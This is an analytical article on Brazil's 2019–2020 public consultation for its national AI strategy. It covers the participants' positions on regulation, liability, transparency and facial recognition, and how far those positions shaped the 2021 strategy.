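# Brazil's 2019–2020 public consultation on its national AI strategy

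## Why Brazil held the consultation and what it asked

Brazil's federal science ministry held a public consultation on artificial intelligence (AI) to ask what a national AI strategy should contain. The consultation ran from 12 December 2019 to early March 2020 on Participa.br, the federal government's online platform for public participation. People and organisations posted about 1,000 comments. The ministry issued the strategy, the Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial (EBIA), in April 2021.

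During the consultation, the ministry was called the Ministry of Science, Technology, Innovations and Communications (MCTIC). It lost the communications portfolio and became the MCTI before it issued the strategy.

### The background in digital policy

The consultation goes back to a promise in a much broader plan, the Brazilian Strategy for Digital Transformation, or E-Digital, which the federal government adopted in March 2018. The plan covers subjects from broadband and data protection to schools and online public services, and includes AI as one new technology among several. The ministry coordinated the plan, and according to the English edition, the *Brazilian Digital Transformation Strategy* (2018), a working group of nine government bodies prepared it for the years 2018 to 2021. In a presentation that November, Miriam Wimmer (2018), then the ministry's director of digital transformation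 policy, quoted the most relevant commitment, which was to assess the likely social and economic effects of disruptive technologies such as AI and big data, and to propose policies to limit the harm and increase the benefit.

The ministry reused that sentence almost word for word in its brief for the consultants it hired in 2019. A shortened version appears in the consultation's official purpose, which was to gather material for a strategy that would increase AI's benefits for the country while mitigating its negative effects. ITS Rio, a research institute in Rio de Janeiro, quoted this purpose at the head of its reply, *Contribuições para a Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2020).

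MCTI's *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2021) describes AI as already marked for priority treatment in E-Digital because it affects the whole country. This is fair but slightly generous, since E-Digital included a commitment to study AI's wider effects and left the policies for later. In April 2019, José Gontijo (2019), one of the ministry's directors, was still describing AI to the Chamber of Deputies in general terms, as a source of enormous benefits and real challenges for governments and citizens. The ministry made AI a formal priority for research projects only in 2020, after it had opened the consultation.

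A second impetus for the consultation came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. In 2019 it adopted a recommendation on responsible AI, better known as the OECD AI Principles, which Brazil endorsed without being a member. Under the principles, as the ministry summarized them, AI should benefit people and the planet. Systems should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and allow human intervention where necessary. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should be able to contest the result. Systems should work safely throughout their lives, and their risks should be continually assessed.

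The ministry writes that it set the themes of the debate in light of these guidelines. *Análise da Consulta Pública sobre Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, a study by Antunes and Vicentin, two researchers at the University of Campinas, also traces the consultation's structure to the OECD. However, the themes only loosely match the OECD text. Research, skills and international cooperation all have counterparts there, but policing, which the ministry made a separate theme, has no heading.

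### Three strands of preparation

MCTI divides the making of the strategy into three stages: hiring specialist consultants, comparing Brazil with other countries, and consulting the public. The stages overlapped, though, as the ministry says the public consultation ran in parallel with the consultants' work.

The consultants came through a technical cooperation project between the ministry and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. As part of this work, academic experts and researchers received a qualitative questionnaire. Its questions covered their familiarity with AI and their views on how to attract companies that would do research in Brazil, which international partnerships to seek, how to use AI in health, public security and other public services, what economic benefits to expect, and which ethical principles to adopt. These were much the same subjects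 as those in the consultation on Participa.br. The ministry mentions no such questionnaire for companies or civil society groups.

The contract required six products from the consultants. The first three were a review of the academic state of the art, an inventory of other countries' AI policies and an inventory of AI projects in Brazil. For the fourth, the consultants were to propose a method and timetable for seeking society's views through public consultations, hearings and meetings with particular sectors, and to draft the necessary documents for the ministry's approval. The fifth was to be an analysis of the responses, and the sixth was to set out diagnoses and "strategic visions" for a Brazilian strategy. The ministry mentions the consultants' study but not their drafts when describing its method, so it is unclear how much of the wording on Participa.br was theirs.

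The consultants' opening products, in UNESCO's *Estratégia Brasileira para a Inteligência Artificial*, are groundwork more than policy; the contract reserved the recommendations for the sixth product. They propose a roadmap based on four pillars: the state of the art, the policies of other countries, the Brazilian research community, and industry from large firms to start-ups. The roadmap was to start from what Brazil already had and to cover jobs and daily life as well as research, industrial development and training. The consultants complained that earlier attempts to interest the government in AI had produced no government policy. Researchers had tried in the 1980s with Portuguese partners and in the 1990s with American ones, and some academic partnerships survived from those attempts.

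The consultants' comparison with other countries covered 28 cases, including two groups of countries (the European Union and the Nordic-Baltic region). Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico and Tunisia were on the list, as well as the United States and China. The ministry also read foreign strategies itself and identified recurring topics: productivity, the restructuring of the labour market, education and professional training, research and innovation, government use of AI, and applications in particular fields such as health, mobility and public security. Nearly all of these became themes of the consultation. The policing theme probably came from this reading, since it does not follow from the OECD principles.

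### The timetable

The ministry first set a deadline of 31 January 2020, which Boston Global Forum reported on 6 January in *Brazil to create national artificial intelligence strategy* (2020). The ministry then extended the consultation to early March. Official sources differ on the last day. An MCTIC slide presentation on the Senate's website gives 2 March, as does ITS Rio, while the strategy gives 3 March. Some summaries, including one by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch, give January as the end date, which matches the original deadline.

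The ministry's first timetable can fairly be criticised for its timing. The consultation opened on 12 December 2019, less than two weeks before Christmas, and was planned to close 50 days later, on 31 January 2020, in the middle of the Brazilian summer holidays. The consultation on E-Digital also lasted 50 days, from 1 August to 20 September 2017, but it ran during ordinary working weeks. It followed months of workshops, meetings with particular sectors and a preliminary online survey of 130 experts, so many of the likely participants already knew the material.

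The extension added 31 days, almost all of them in February, and brought the total to 81 (or 82, if the consultation closed on 3 March). Even allowing for Carnival, this gave universities, companies and associations several normal weeks in which to write, and more time overall than E-Digital had offered. It was less useful to those who had already hurried to meet the original deadline. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within an American law firm, sent its comments on 30 January, one day before that deadline, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Submits Comments to Brazil MCTIC on Creating a National AI Strategy*. The ministry started the consultation in a bad month, but the extension largely made up for that, so lack of time does not convincingly explain whatever the consultation failed to collect.

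### The nine axes

The ministry divided the subject into nine themes, which it called axes (*eixos*). Three apply to every use of AI: legislation, regulation and ethical use; AI governance; and international aspects. The other six each cover a particular field: qualifications for a digital future; the workforce; research, development, innovation and entrepreneurship; application in the productive sectors; application in the public sector; and public security. The public could also comment on a separate section on "priorities and objectives".

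The axis on legislation and ethics contained the broadest choices. Four of its questions, in paraphrase, were:

1. How can researchers and users of AI build ethical principles into their work?
2. Which ethical principles should Brazil observe?
3. Does it make sense to adopt a general law on AI, or would selective updates to existing legislation do?
4. In which fields is it most urgent to update the current rules (for example public security, autonomous vehicles or health)?

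The first two questions presuppose that Brazil should have ethical principles for AI and concern only which ones and how to apply them. The third offers a choice between a general law and selective updates to existing laws. A general law would set common duties for AI wherever people use it, whereas selective updates would leave each field with its own rules and change them only where they had failed. It was also rather early to ask this, because Brazil's general data protection law (LGPD), passed in 2018, was not due to take effect until August 2020. Participants had to judge whether existing law was enough before the most relevant part of it applied.

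Public security, which in Brazil chiefly means policing and crime prevention, was the first example in the fourth question above and also had its own axis. Like the others, the page for that axis briefly described applications and dilemmas and then invited discussion. The central dilemma was facial recognition. A camera system that matches faces against a list of wanted people can help the police find a suspect, but a false match can put an innocent person in custody. Idec's *Síntese da contribuição para consulta pública*, which summarizes the Brazilian consumer association's reply, points out that such errors fall especially on Black people. It also points out that the LGPD does not fully apply to public security, so the general safeguards on personal data are weakest where a mistaken decision can deprive someone of their liberty. This led to two further questions, whether Brazil needed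 a separate data protection law for policing and whether some police uses of AI should be allowed at all. Antunes and Vicentin found that the themes of the replies included the first of these questions, people's control over information about themselves, and the diversity of the teams that build police systems.

The questions on the remaining cross-cutting axes, governance and international aspects, required less of non-specialists. Governance covered arrangements, both within organisations and above them, for holding developers and users of AI accountable. The international axis covered Brazil's place in a field that a few countries dominate, and which partners it should cooperate with.

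The axis "Qualifications for a digital future" covered education, including the use of AI in the classroom. The workforce axis covered which jobs AI would remove or create and how to retrain the people affected. Under research and innovation, the ministry asked which policies would strengthen centres for AI research, testing and education, how to attract more private investment in AI research in Brazil, and how to get universities, technology companies and government bodies to work together. For the public sector, it asked which areas should be priorities for using AI to solve administrative problems. The productive-sector axis covered AI in business, where Idec, among others, raised biased algorithms and the danger that pricing software might let competitors collude without agreeing to.

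The broadest questions were not tied to any one axis. Digital Watch's launch notice, *Brazil plans national AI strategy*, reported that the ministry wanted to hear how AI could help with the country's main problems and which areas should come first. The Boston Global Forum item added that the ministry also wanted to hear what limits there should be. Such answers fit naturally in the section on priorities and objectives.

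The ministry consistently counts nine axes. Idec also counts nine but lists ten items, because it includes this extra section, "priorities and objectives", as the first. Its numbering ends at nine only because two items share the number six. Hunton Andrews Kurth counts eight axes without explaining the figure, probably because two neighbouring themes were merged. The Digital Watch notice merges two in this way, listing AI in "the productive sector and public safety" as one theme.

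### Questions without a draft

For each axis, the ministry published a short text and a list of discussion points, most of them questions. It set no targets and proposed no programmes. ITS Rio understood the purpose at this stage as raising and answering questions about the changes AI would bring, with a national plan to set targets and programmes later.

Microsoft's response, *Consulta Pública referente à Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, treats the consultation text as a draft strategy. It carries the heading "comments on the draft", and in it the company thanks the ministry for the chance to comment on its proposed strategy. The mistake, if it was one, is understandable. ITS Rio also uses the word "proposal" for the text under each axis, and in 2017 the government had put a full draft of E-Digital online and then revised it in response to comments.

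When a government consults on a draft, participants can object to a particular measure, ask who will pay for it, or suggest better wording, and anyone can later compare the draft with the final version. Open questions let participants contribute before officials have settled on an answer, which helps people with ideas the ministry has not considered. But broad questions also encourage broad answers. And because there was no draft of the strategy to compare with the final version, it is much harder to tell which comments changed anything.

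The telecommunications side of the ministry ran the consultation. Idec names the Telecommunications Secretariat as the office responsible, and CIPL addressed its comments to the Department of Telecommunications. However, the title page of the 2021 strategy lists the Secretariat for Entrepreneurship and Innovation. The people who wrote the questions and received the replies therefore probably did not write the strategy.

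Each axis had its own page on Participa.br. Participants could comment on the introductory text, on any single discussion point, or on the proposal as a whole, and could reply to other comments. Anyone could read the comments and see who had posted them. Each comment counted as a separate contribution, so a participant who commented on several questions would appear several times. ITS Rio's submission, for example, consists of ten numbered contributions, of which eight answer specific questions and two are general comments on the international and workforce axes.

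## Who took part and what they asked for

The consultation drew 972 contributions from only 110 people and organisations, an average of almost nine each, with large differences between categories. The counts and the most detailed breakdown come from *Inteligência Artificial e participação na América Latina* (Hernández, Canales and de Souza, 2022), a comparison of four countries for the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales.

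| Category | Participants | Contributions | Contributions per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 68 | 521 | 7.7 |
| Private sector | 19 | 194 | 10.2 |
| Civil society | 15 | 150 | 10.0 |
| Academia | 6 | 103 | 17.2 |
| Government | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Total | 110 | 972 | 8.8 |

On these figures, individuals wrote more than half of the comments, but on average each wrote fewer than a company, association or university did. Academic participants had the highest average, but there were only six of them, so one very active contributor could account for much of it. Companies and civil society groups posted about ten comments each, and companies posted more in total almost entirely because there were four more of them. The counts therefore give little evidence that companies dominated the consultation.

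However, the number of comments is a crude measure of who was heard. A contribution could be a single line or a long essay, and ITS Rio's answer on ethical principles alone takes up about seven pages. Some "individuals" gave affiliations with companies or research centres, so they were not necessarily members of the general public.

### Two counts that disagree

Antunes and Vicentin counted 908 contributions, fewer than the Derechos Digitales study. They attributed 39.87% of them to individuals, compared with 53.6% in that study, and two to government, compared with four.

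Both studies used ITS Rio's tabulation of the comments, which sorted the contributors into five sectors. Antunes and Vicentin kept those sectors. The figures in the table above come from someone Hernández and colleagues consulted, whose team reclassified the participants in ITS Rio's data. The reclassification explains why the shares differ, but neither study explains why one total is 64 higher than the other. The ministry's figures do not resolve this difference, since the strategy mentions about 1,000 contributions, while Brazil's reply to WIPO's *Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2020), a survey by the UN agency for intellectual property, mentions "more than 900".

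The difference in totals matters less than the difference in how the two teams classified commenters. Antunes and Vicentin's percentage implies 362 comments from individuals, 159 fewer than the other count. Even if all 64 of the extra comments in the other count came from individuals, the teams must have classified at least 95 comments differently. Companies, universities and civil society together wrote about 60% of the comments on Antunes and Vicentin's count and 46% on the other. Individuals were the largest single group, but they may not have written the majority.

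Antunes and Vicentin also counted comments by theme. The axis on legislation, regulation and ethical use attracted 28% of the total, while an even spread over the nine axes and the extra section on priorities would have given each about 10%. Part of the difference may be due to the number of questions the ministry asked on that axis, because every answer counted as a separate comment.

For the public security axis, Antunes and Vicentin also listed the sources that contributors cited. Nearly 69% of the 67 different sources were scientific publications or standards and recommendations. Academia and civil society supplied 95% of the references, although the sectors had posted similar numbers of comments. Companies and individuals may have had good arguments, but they gave the ministry very little evidence it could use to check them.

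### Who was missing

Of the 68 individuals, 57 were men and 11 (16%) were women. The ministry took no steps to encourage a more equal balance and made no specific effort to reach marginalised groups or people far from the large cities. Hernández and colleagues could not tell from the data whether any people from these groups had taken part. This was a particular weakness on public security, because the ministry could not know whether it had heard from the Black Brazilians most exposed to errors in facial recognition.

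The evidence on what hindered participation comes from two participants, from civil society and academia. They agreed that the ministry had not publicised the consultation widely (it used its website and Twitter) and that the lack of public hearings had prevented deeper debate. Some links to the pages for individual axes did not work. One participant found it hard to move between themes on the platform, but the other had no trouble.

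Neither informant reported a financial barrier, and one explained that they had the equipment they needed. However, people without a computer or a decent connection could not have taken part, so they would not have been among those interviewed. Holding the consultation online spared people the journey to Brasília, but only if they had internet access, because the ministry provided no other way to comment. The ministry also offered no training to smaller organisations that lacked expertise in AI.

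One informant made a more technical complaint, that comment boxes tied to particular topics suit a consultation on a draft, but that with open questions it would have been easier to submit a complete document. Microsoft apparently agreed, since it wrote its comments as a signed 16-page letter. The letter counts as several contributions if the company pasted it into the platform in pieces, but it may be missing from the totals if the company sent it directly to the ministry.

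The process also had strengths. Anyone could register and comment on equal terms, and the informants found the rules clear. The ministry published the contributions, which allowed outsiders to count them. Deaf users could translate the text into Brazilian sign language with VLibras, a free government tool, though this was already in place before the consultation. Hernández and colleagues considered 81 days a reasonable period and saw the number of contributions as a sign of real commitment. That last judgement is a little generous, because the 972 comments came from only 110 participants, which is not many for a national strategy.

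The same study also covers Colombia, where the government set comment periods of 14 to 22 days for its AI documents and provided no accessibility measures for people with disabilities. It held six online discussion sessions, all invitation-only. Brazil's consultation was more open and gave people longer to comment, but it never brought participants together to debate one another. One informant thought that a technology with such large ethical and economic effects deserved a broader and more plural debate. A few open hearings would have been an inexpensive way to provide it.

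### A new law or the existing ones

Idec, ITS Rio, Microsoft and CIPL have quite different interests and show what the debate might have looked like. All four organisations had lawyers or researchers to write for them, so they are not typical of the 110 participants. The software industry's trade association BSA (2022) also made recommendations on AI regulation in Brazil, but it addressed them to a committee of jurists in the Senate two years after the consultation closed, so they are not evidence of what the industry told the ministry.

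The four disagreed most openly over whether Brazil needed an AI law. Idec considered one essential and wanted it to set out procedures for using AI, provide redress for violations of rights, and require developers to build ethical principles into their systems from the design stage.

ITS Rio wanted the government to write the strategy first, use it to identify the sectors that AI affected most, and only then decide what legislation was necessary. Any new provision should meet three conditions:

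1. Existing law does not deal with the issue.
2. There is clear evidence that a new rule is needed.
3. The technology has developed far enough for legislators to understand its effects.

ITS Rio warned against a law based on speculation, unfounded fears or fantasies about AI. It gave this advice after a survey of 20 national strategies, but the survey does not really settle the matter. ITS Rio itself reported, citing a study by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that France, Germany, Mexico and India all stressed the importance of AI-specific legislation precisely because the technology changes so fast.

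ITS Rio's first condition is hard to object to. The third is more troublesome, because a legislature can always find some new development whose effects nobody yet understands. The second is also a problem, because evidence of harm is difficult to gather while nobody has to disclose how their systems work. A country may need some rules to get the evidence it is waiting for. ITS Rio did support some oversight. It wanted the strategy to adopt the principles of the LGPD, such as transparency and non-discrimination, even for AI systems that use no personal data, and to give guidance on creating a specialised body to set standards.

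Microsoft was the most reluctant to see AI regulated. It argued that in some cases the technology should mature before governments made any rules, and that society first had to agree on the principles. It therefore wanted the strategy to focus on encouraging and funding AI, and to avoid rules that might slow its adoption. Microsoft added that AI's developers possibly understand it better than anyone, which is a good reason to consult companies but a weaker reason to follow their advice on when to regulate them.

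CIPL left it to Brazil to decide whether to regulate AI. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth, it recommended that any regulation take a layered approach, in which the government would first look at what the LGPD already covers, then reward companies for responsible practices and experiment with new forms of supervision. One of these would be a "regulatory sandbox" run by the national data protection authority (ANPD), where companies could try out new systems under its supervision.

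### Liability

The disagreement over whether AI needed a new law largely disappears on liability, because Idec, the strongest advocate of a new law, wanted courts to apply the rules in Brazil's existing consumer protection code to AI. Under the code, a company can be liable for a defective product or service even if it was not negligent, and the consumer can claim against any company in the supply chain. A court can also reverse the burden of proof, so that the company has to show it was not at fault.

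If a faulty system caused a bank to refuse someone a loan, an ordinary negligence rule would require the customer to show what the bank or its software supplier did wrong, which is nearly impossible without access to the system. Idec's approach puts that burden on the companies, which have the information. It argued that courts could do the same outside consumer cases, using the civil code's provisions on risky activities and the civil procedure code's provisions on the burden of proof. This argument is less convincing because it requires treating AI as a risky activity, and a system that sorts emails is not obviously one.

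Microsoft agreed that those who design and deploy AI should be responsible for how it works, but the arrangements it described were internal: principles, staff training, people charged with compliance, and a way for employees to raise concerns. It gave its own systems extra review if they could deny someone an important service such as housing or credit, cause physical or emotional harm, or seriously restrict human rights. It wanted the government to encourage others to adopt such risk-based methods voluntarily. CIPL also stressed accountability within organisations.

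Good internal controls may well prevent harm, and Idec's proposals do less to prevent it. But internal controls do not determine who pays when they fail. The two approaches could easily coexist, and a company facing strict liability would have a much better reason to take its internal review seriously.

### Explanations and human review

All four organisations supported explanations of automated decisions. They differed over whether outsiders should be able to check them.

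Microsoft proposed disclosing who developed a system and how, what data they trained it on, how it contributed to decisions about people, and how much human review took place. Its idea of transparency did not include auditing algorithms, which it saw as a threat to intellectual property and trade secrets. Idec wanted systems that outsiders could trace and audit. It proposed that developers prepare an impact report in advance, describing the data, the method and the measures to reduce risk. Where the risks to personal data were high, the report could be compulsory, and the ANPD might have to approve it.

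Microsoft's list would help someone understand a decision, and it is more specific than most of what companies say on the subject. But the public would have to trust the company's account. An audit does not have to involve publishing the code, because a regulator can inspect a system in confidence. Idec's model of a report to the ANPD would allow this, so the conflict with trade secrets is less serious than Microsoft suggested.

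ITS Rio mostly reported what other countries were doing. France, India and Italy wanted to open up the "black box" of AI, so that either the researchers or the computer itself could explain a decision. Italy's strategy also warned that people and companies might learn to game a system once they knew how it worked. None of the other three dealt with this problem, which is a real one in areas such as fraud detection.

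Idec and CIPL took fairly similar positions on human review. Idec wanted humans to keep the final decision wherever AI put people's rights at risk. CIPL called for human intervention when a decision carried a high risk of harm, but thought organisations were best placed to define how the review should work and should have the flexibility to do so. A company could satisfy CIPL's version by having an employee hurriedly approve whatever the computer suggests. Idec did not say how to prevent that either, but the periodic reports and outside supervision it proposed would make it easier to notice.

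### Data and copyright

Idec and Microsoft both wanted more open data, for different reasons. Microsoft called for the government to publish its data in a structured, machine-readable form so that developers could build new services with it. It cited European estimates of the money saved, jobs created and lives saved through better use of public data. Idec was more interested in scrutiny, because a system is easier to audit when people can examine the data behind it.

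Idec also wanted open datasets to protect personal data and represent the diversity of the population. It asked that public bodies share personal data only with a legal basis and for a specific purpose, and that they share as little as possible. Microsoft accepted that AI systems must comply with data protection law, but wanted policies that would protect privacy while still giving those systems the data they needed. The two positions hardly differ for weather records or bus timetables, but they could lead to quite different policies for health records.

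Copyright barely featured. Microsoft raised intellectual property chiefly as an objection to audits, and neither it nor Idec asked for a change to copyright law, such as a rule on whether developers may train AI on protected works. In its reply to WIPO, Brazil said it had no measures of this kind but that there was a "possibility and opportunity" to include them in the strategy.

### Skills and international partners

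Microsoft devoted several pages to jobs. It cited a 2019 study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, that simulated 15 years of AI adoption at three speeds. In each case, low-skilled jobs declined and skilled jobs increased, while wages rose for both groups. Microsoft concluded that AI would improve workers' welfare. However, the newspaper report it gave as its source was about a possible rise in unemployment of up to four percentage points, which Microsoft did not mention.

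Its main proposal on this subject was to add the basics of computing and programming to the national school curriculum, as England had done in 2014. It also asked the government to fund AI research without restricting the money to particular sectors. Idec would allow AI in the classroom only as a teaching aid, with parental consent, and never for surveillance.

On international cooperation, ITS Rio saw an opportunity for Brazil to lead a Latin American strategy or join a wider one, since Mexico and India had both said they wanted to lead cooperation among developing countries but little had come of it. CIPL put more emphasis on established institutions such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the European Commission's expert group on AI.

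### Facial recognition

Microsoft otherwise warned against early rules, but it agreed that the government should regulate facial recognition, a technology the company itself sold. It argued that facial recognition deserved special treatment because cameras can capture faces at a distance, without people's knowledge or consent, and can end anonymity in public places on a scale that was not possible before.

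Microsoft proposed that the law forbid the police to use facial recognition for continuous surveillance of specific people in public, except where this struck an adequate balance between public safety and civil liberties. Most police forces could probably claim that exception unless the law also required something definite, such as a judge's permission. Microsoft offered to discuss the details with the government.

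Idec worried about false matches and wanted a special assessment before the police adopted any such system, more openness about its use and purpose, and human review of decisions that affected human rights. It also recommended applying some of the LGPD's safeguards to policing, or even a moratorium or a ban while the government studied how to regulate the field. Idec thought AI should be banned in any sector where discrimination was both likely and serious.

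CIPL commented only on the three cross-cutting axes, so it made no proposals specific to policing. ITS Rio noted that many of the documents it had surveyed called for specific rules on surveillance. Legislation on this one use of AI therefore had a fair amount of support, even among organisations that were wary of a general law. The remaining disagreement was about whether the police could use the technology in the meantime. Idec suggested a moratorium until the rules were ready, whereas Microsoft's proposal would let the police continue while the government wrote them.

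## How the answers were used in the 2021 strategy

The ministry adopted the strategy 13 months after the consultation closed. The minister, Marcos Pontes, issued it through Ordinance 4.617 of 6 April 2021, which the official gazette published on 9 April. He called the strategy's publication the realisation of a dream in the ministry's bulletin *Ministro Marcos Pontes celebra 60 anos do voo de Yuri Gagarin* (2021).

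According to MCTI's slides, the ordinance created the strategy, set out its purposes and the ministry's duties, and included the strategy's text as an annex. The duties listed by Hernández and colleagues include setting up governance arrangements, coordinating the work, inviting other institutions to help, and publishing evaluation reports.

Three months later, Pontes issued Ordinance 4.979 of 13 July 2021 (MCTI, 2021). Its only two articles replace the annex with a new text and bring the change into force on publication, which was on 15 July. Pontes did not give a reason for the new version or mark the changes. The ordinance did not change the ministry's duties.

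An ordinance is an administrative act that a minister can issue alone. It ranks below laws and presidential decrees, and it directs the ministry but creates no new obligations for companies or the public. Pontes therefore needed no vote in Congress, but a later minister could replace the strategy just as easily. E-Digital had more authority because the president approved it by decree. In its evaluation of the policy, Brazil's Senate describes the AI strategy as a guiding document, which seems about right.

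### Objectives and chapters

The strategy has six objectives:

1. Contribute to ethical principles for responsible AI.
2. Promote sustained investment in AI research and development.
3. Remove barriers to innovation in AI.
4. Train professionals to work with AI.
5. Encourage Brazilian AI internationally.
6. Promote cooperation between government, companies and research centres.

The ministry had told the public that it wanted to increase AI's benefits and mitigate its negative effects. Five of the strategy's objectives are about the benefits. Only the first objective clearly concerns the negative effects, and it commits the ministry to contributing to ethical principles but not to adopting any.

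The chapters give more weight to safeguards. Each one usually includes foreign examples and research findings, and ends with a list of strategic actions. The July text contains 73 actions, and more than a third are in the two chapters on legislation and governance.

| Chapter | Strategic actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation, regulation and ethical use | 12 | Develop techniques to identify and treat algorithmic bias |
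| AI governance | 15 | Create a Brazilian AI observatory |
| International aspects | 4 | Promote exports of Brazilian AI systems |
| Qualifications for a digital future | 9 | Train teachers in technology |
| Workforce and training | 6 | Encourage employers to keep training their staff |
| Research, development, innovation and entrepreneurship | 7 | Define priority areas for investment in AI |
| Application in the productive sectors | 4 | Build networks between start-ups and smaller companies |
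| Application in the public sector | 10 | Investigate complaints about automated decisions quickly |
| Public security | 6 | Draft a data protection law for public security |

The strategy's chapters follow the nine axes of the consultation almost exactly. This is weak evidence that the comments influenced the strategy, because the ministry had chosen the axes before the consultation opened.

In an extra section on "priorities and objectives", the ministry asked the public which areas should come first. The question suited a public consultation very well, but the strategy leaves it open, and one of the actions in its research chapter is to define the priority areas. Other chapters name two sets of promising fields without choosing between them. The first is health, cities, industry and rural areas, which the ministry took from a 2019 government plan for internet-connected devices. The second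 is farming, mining and petrochemicals, which it describes as sectors where Brazil already has an advantage.

### Study first, regulate later

The consultation had also asked whether Brazil should pass a general law on AI or update selected existing laws. The ministry postponed the choice, arguing that Brazil was still adopting AI gradually and that the LGPD, which had just come into force, already dealt with several of the issues. It concluded that Brazil should study AI's effects in different sectors and avoid regulation that might needlessly limit innovation. The corresponding action in the strategy is to map legal barriers to AI and identify laws that may need updating.

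Much depends on the word "needlessly", because nobody defends needless limits. The ministry offered four conditions for any future regulation:

1. It should build on existing law.
2. It should set principles and outcomes.
3. It should weigh risks against benefits, with the individual at the centre.
4. It should include an assessment of the impact in context.

MCTI presents these conditions as the shared understanding of everyone involved but cites no evidence of this agreement. Idec could probably have accepted most of the conditions, but it considered an AI law essential and did not get one. The ministry's position is much closer to that of ITS Rio, which had wanted the strategy to come before any decision on legislation. The ministry also gave Microsoft much of what the company wanted.

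In the governance chapter, however, the ministry was more cautious about dangerous uses. It invoked the precautionary principle, which allows a government to act against a serious risk before the evidence is complete. It said officials should look for high-risk applications, such as medical systems that lives depend on or police monitoring of public spaces. It also said that intervention should be proportionate to the risk and that any restrictions should apply only to specific uses.

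This is in slight tension with the advice to study the effects first. The two positions are compatible if Brazil delays a general law but acts early on a few dangerous uses, which is probably what the ministry meant. The ministry did not say who should decide which uses are dangerous enough.

The ministry was more willing to set conditions for the government's own purchases. It proposed that public tenders require suppliers to offer ethical AI. It gave the example of a maximum rate of false matches for facial recognition systems but did not suggest a figure.

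### Looking for the submissions in the text

The ministry writes that the roughly 1,000 contributions served as a basis for the strategy, but does not say which ones it used. Hernández and colleagues found that the ministry gave no reasons for accepting or rejecting comments and published no record of how it discussed them. One of the two participants they consulted said that nobody had responded to their contributions.

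Comparing the strategy's wording with the answers can show a resemblance but cannot prove influence, because the ministry was also reading foreign strategies, the OECD principles and its consultants' work, which contain many of the same ideas. CIPL, for example, had asked for a regulatory sandbox, and the strategy recommends several, but the ministry had also come across sandboxes in its survey of other countries. Some of the strategy's material, such as an account of a July 2020 seminar on police data, is too recent to have come from the consultation.

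The strategy's closest resemblances are to Microsoft's letter. Its governance chapter recommends that organisations train staff, make people responsible for compliance, and give employees a way to raise concerns, all of which Microsoft had described as its own practices. It also encourages organisations to set up data review boards or ethics committees to check that new uses of data respect the values of the organisation and of society. All of these measures are voluntary, as Microsoft wanted.

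In the workforce chapter, MCTI cites the same Fundação Getulio Vargas simulation as Microsoft and likewise concludes that AI will improve workers' welfare. It reports wage increases of 7% for less skilled jobs and 14.72% for more skilled ones but, like Microsoft, omits the possible rise in unemployment. The ministry could have found the study on its own, but the shared conclusion and omission are better evidence of influence than agreement on a general idea that many people had.

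The ministry shared only some of Microsoft's optimism. In the same chapter, it cites an estimate by Ipea, a federal economic research institute, that automation could threaten the jobs of 35 million formal workers by 2050. Microsoft also asked for computing and programming to be added to the national school curriculum, but the strategy only proposes assessing the possibility of including them more clearly.

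Idec's influence, if it had any, is easiest to see in the education chapter. Like Idec, the ministry supports AI as a teaching aid and says schools should avoid using it to monitor children. It omits the parental consent that Idec wanted, and "avoid" is weaker than a ban. Any group concerned with children's rights could have made the same suggestion.

The ministry's wording on human review is closer to CIPL's threshold of a high risk of harm than to Idec's threshold of any risk to people's rights. One of the strategy's actions is to create parameters for human intervention where an automated decision carries a high risk of harm. Another is to encourage companies and public bodies to develop review mechanisms suited to their own circumstances, much as CIPL had asked.

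The ministry illustrates the difference in risk with two uses of facial recognition. If a border system wrongly refuses someone entry, human intervention is critical to correcting the mistake, but nobody needs to intervene if a shop screen shows a young professional an advertisement meant for pensioners. Both cases are easy to judge, and a refused loan would have been a more useful test because it is much more common than a mistake at the border and can still do serious damage.

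On copyright, the strategy's text goes further than the known requests. MCTI mentions the need for a new copyright exception to allow text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, which usually involves copying them. It also refers to a WIPO meeting on AI where the subject came up. The idea may have come from a consultation participant, but the WIPO discussions are a more obvious source. None of the strategic actions mentions copyright.

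Regional cooperation is the only subject on which a participant claimed success. This participant, an informant for Hernández and colleagues, said the strategy had incorporated their proposals, especially on regional integration and cooperation in developing AI. The international chapter does call for more cooperation through Mercosul, the South American trade bloc, and through BRICS and IBAS, two groups of large developing countries. It also mentions the UN's economic commission for Latin America. However, none of the chapter's four actions names a region or a partner. ITS Rio's suggestion that Brazil might lead a Latin American strategy became a general call for Brazil to be proactive abroad.

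### Policing and facial recognition

Antunes and Vicentin made the most direct comparison, reading the contributions on public security alongside the final strategy. They concluded that the strategy covered only superficially a data protection law for policing, people's control over information about themselves, and diversity in the teams that develop police systems. They also wanted a clearer position on whether the police should use facial recognition at all, and specific measures to reduce wrongful arrests.

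The chapter's six actions are to:

1. set up supervision of how public security bodies use AI;
2. encourage those bodies to prepare a data protection impact report before they use AI for monitoring;
3. give people under surveillance effective ways to respond;
4. publish statistics and results;
5. draft a data protection law for public security;
6. create a regulatory sandbox for privacy in police systems.

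The criticism about the law is somewhat harsh, because the strategy lists drafting one as an explicit action, and MCTI explains why the LGPD is not enough and which of its principles should apply in the meantime. But MCTI says little about what the new law should contain. A committee of jurists appointed by the Chamber of Deputies was already drafting one, so the action mostly supported work already under way.

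The criticism is fairer on control over personal information. The public security chapter mentions constitutional rights to privacy and to one's own image, and its third action would give people a way to respond to surveillance. That is useful, but people can respond only after learning that the police are watching them, and the ministry did not propose to notify them. The chapter has no action on diverse teams. The workforce chapter encourages diversity of gender, race and sexual orientation among AI developers, though not specifically for police systems.

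Facial recognition receives the most attention. The ministry reports that it led to 10% of the arrests by one Rio de Janeiro police battalion between July and October 2019. It also cites tests by the US standards institute NIST in which false matches were more common for African and Asian faces than for white European ones, and for women than for men. A Brazilian research centre, CESeC, counted 151 people arrested with the help of the technology in four states in 2019. Race was known for only 42 of them, of whom 90.5% were Black. These figures do not show how many arrests were mistaken, but they were a good reason to ask for better records. Some of this evidence may have come from the sources that contributors cited.

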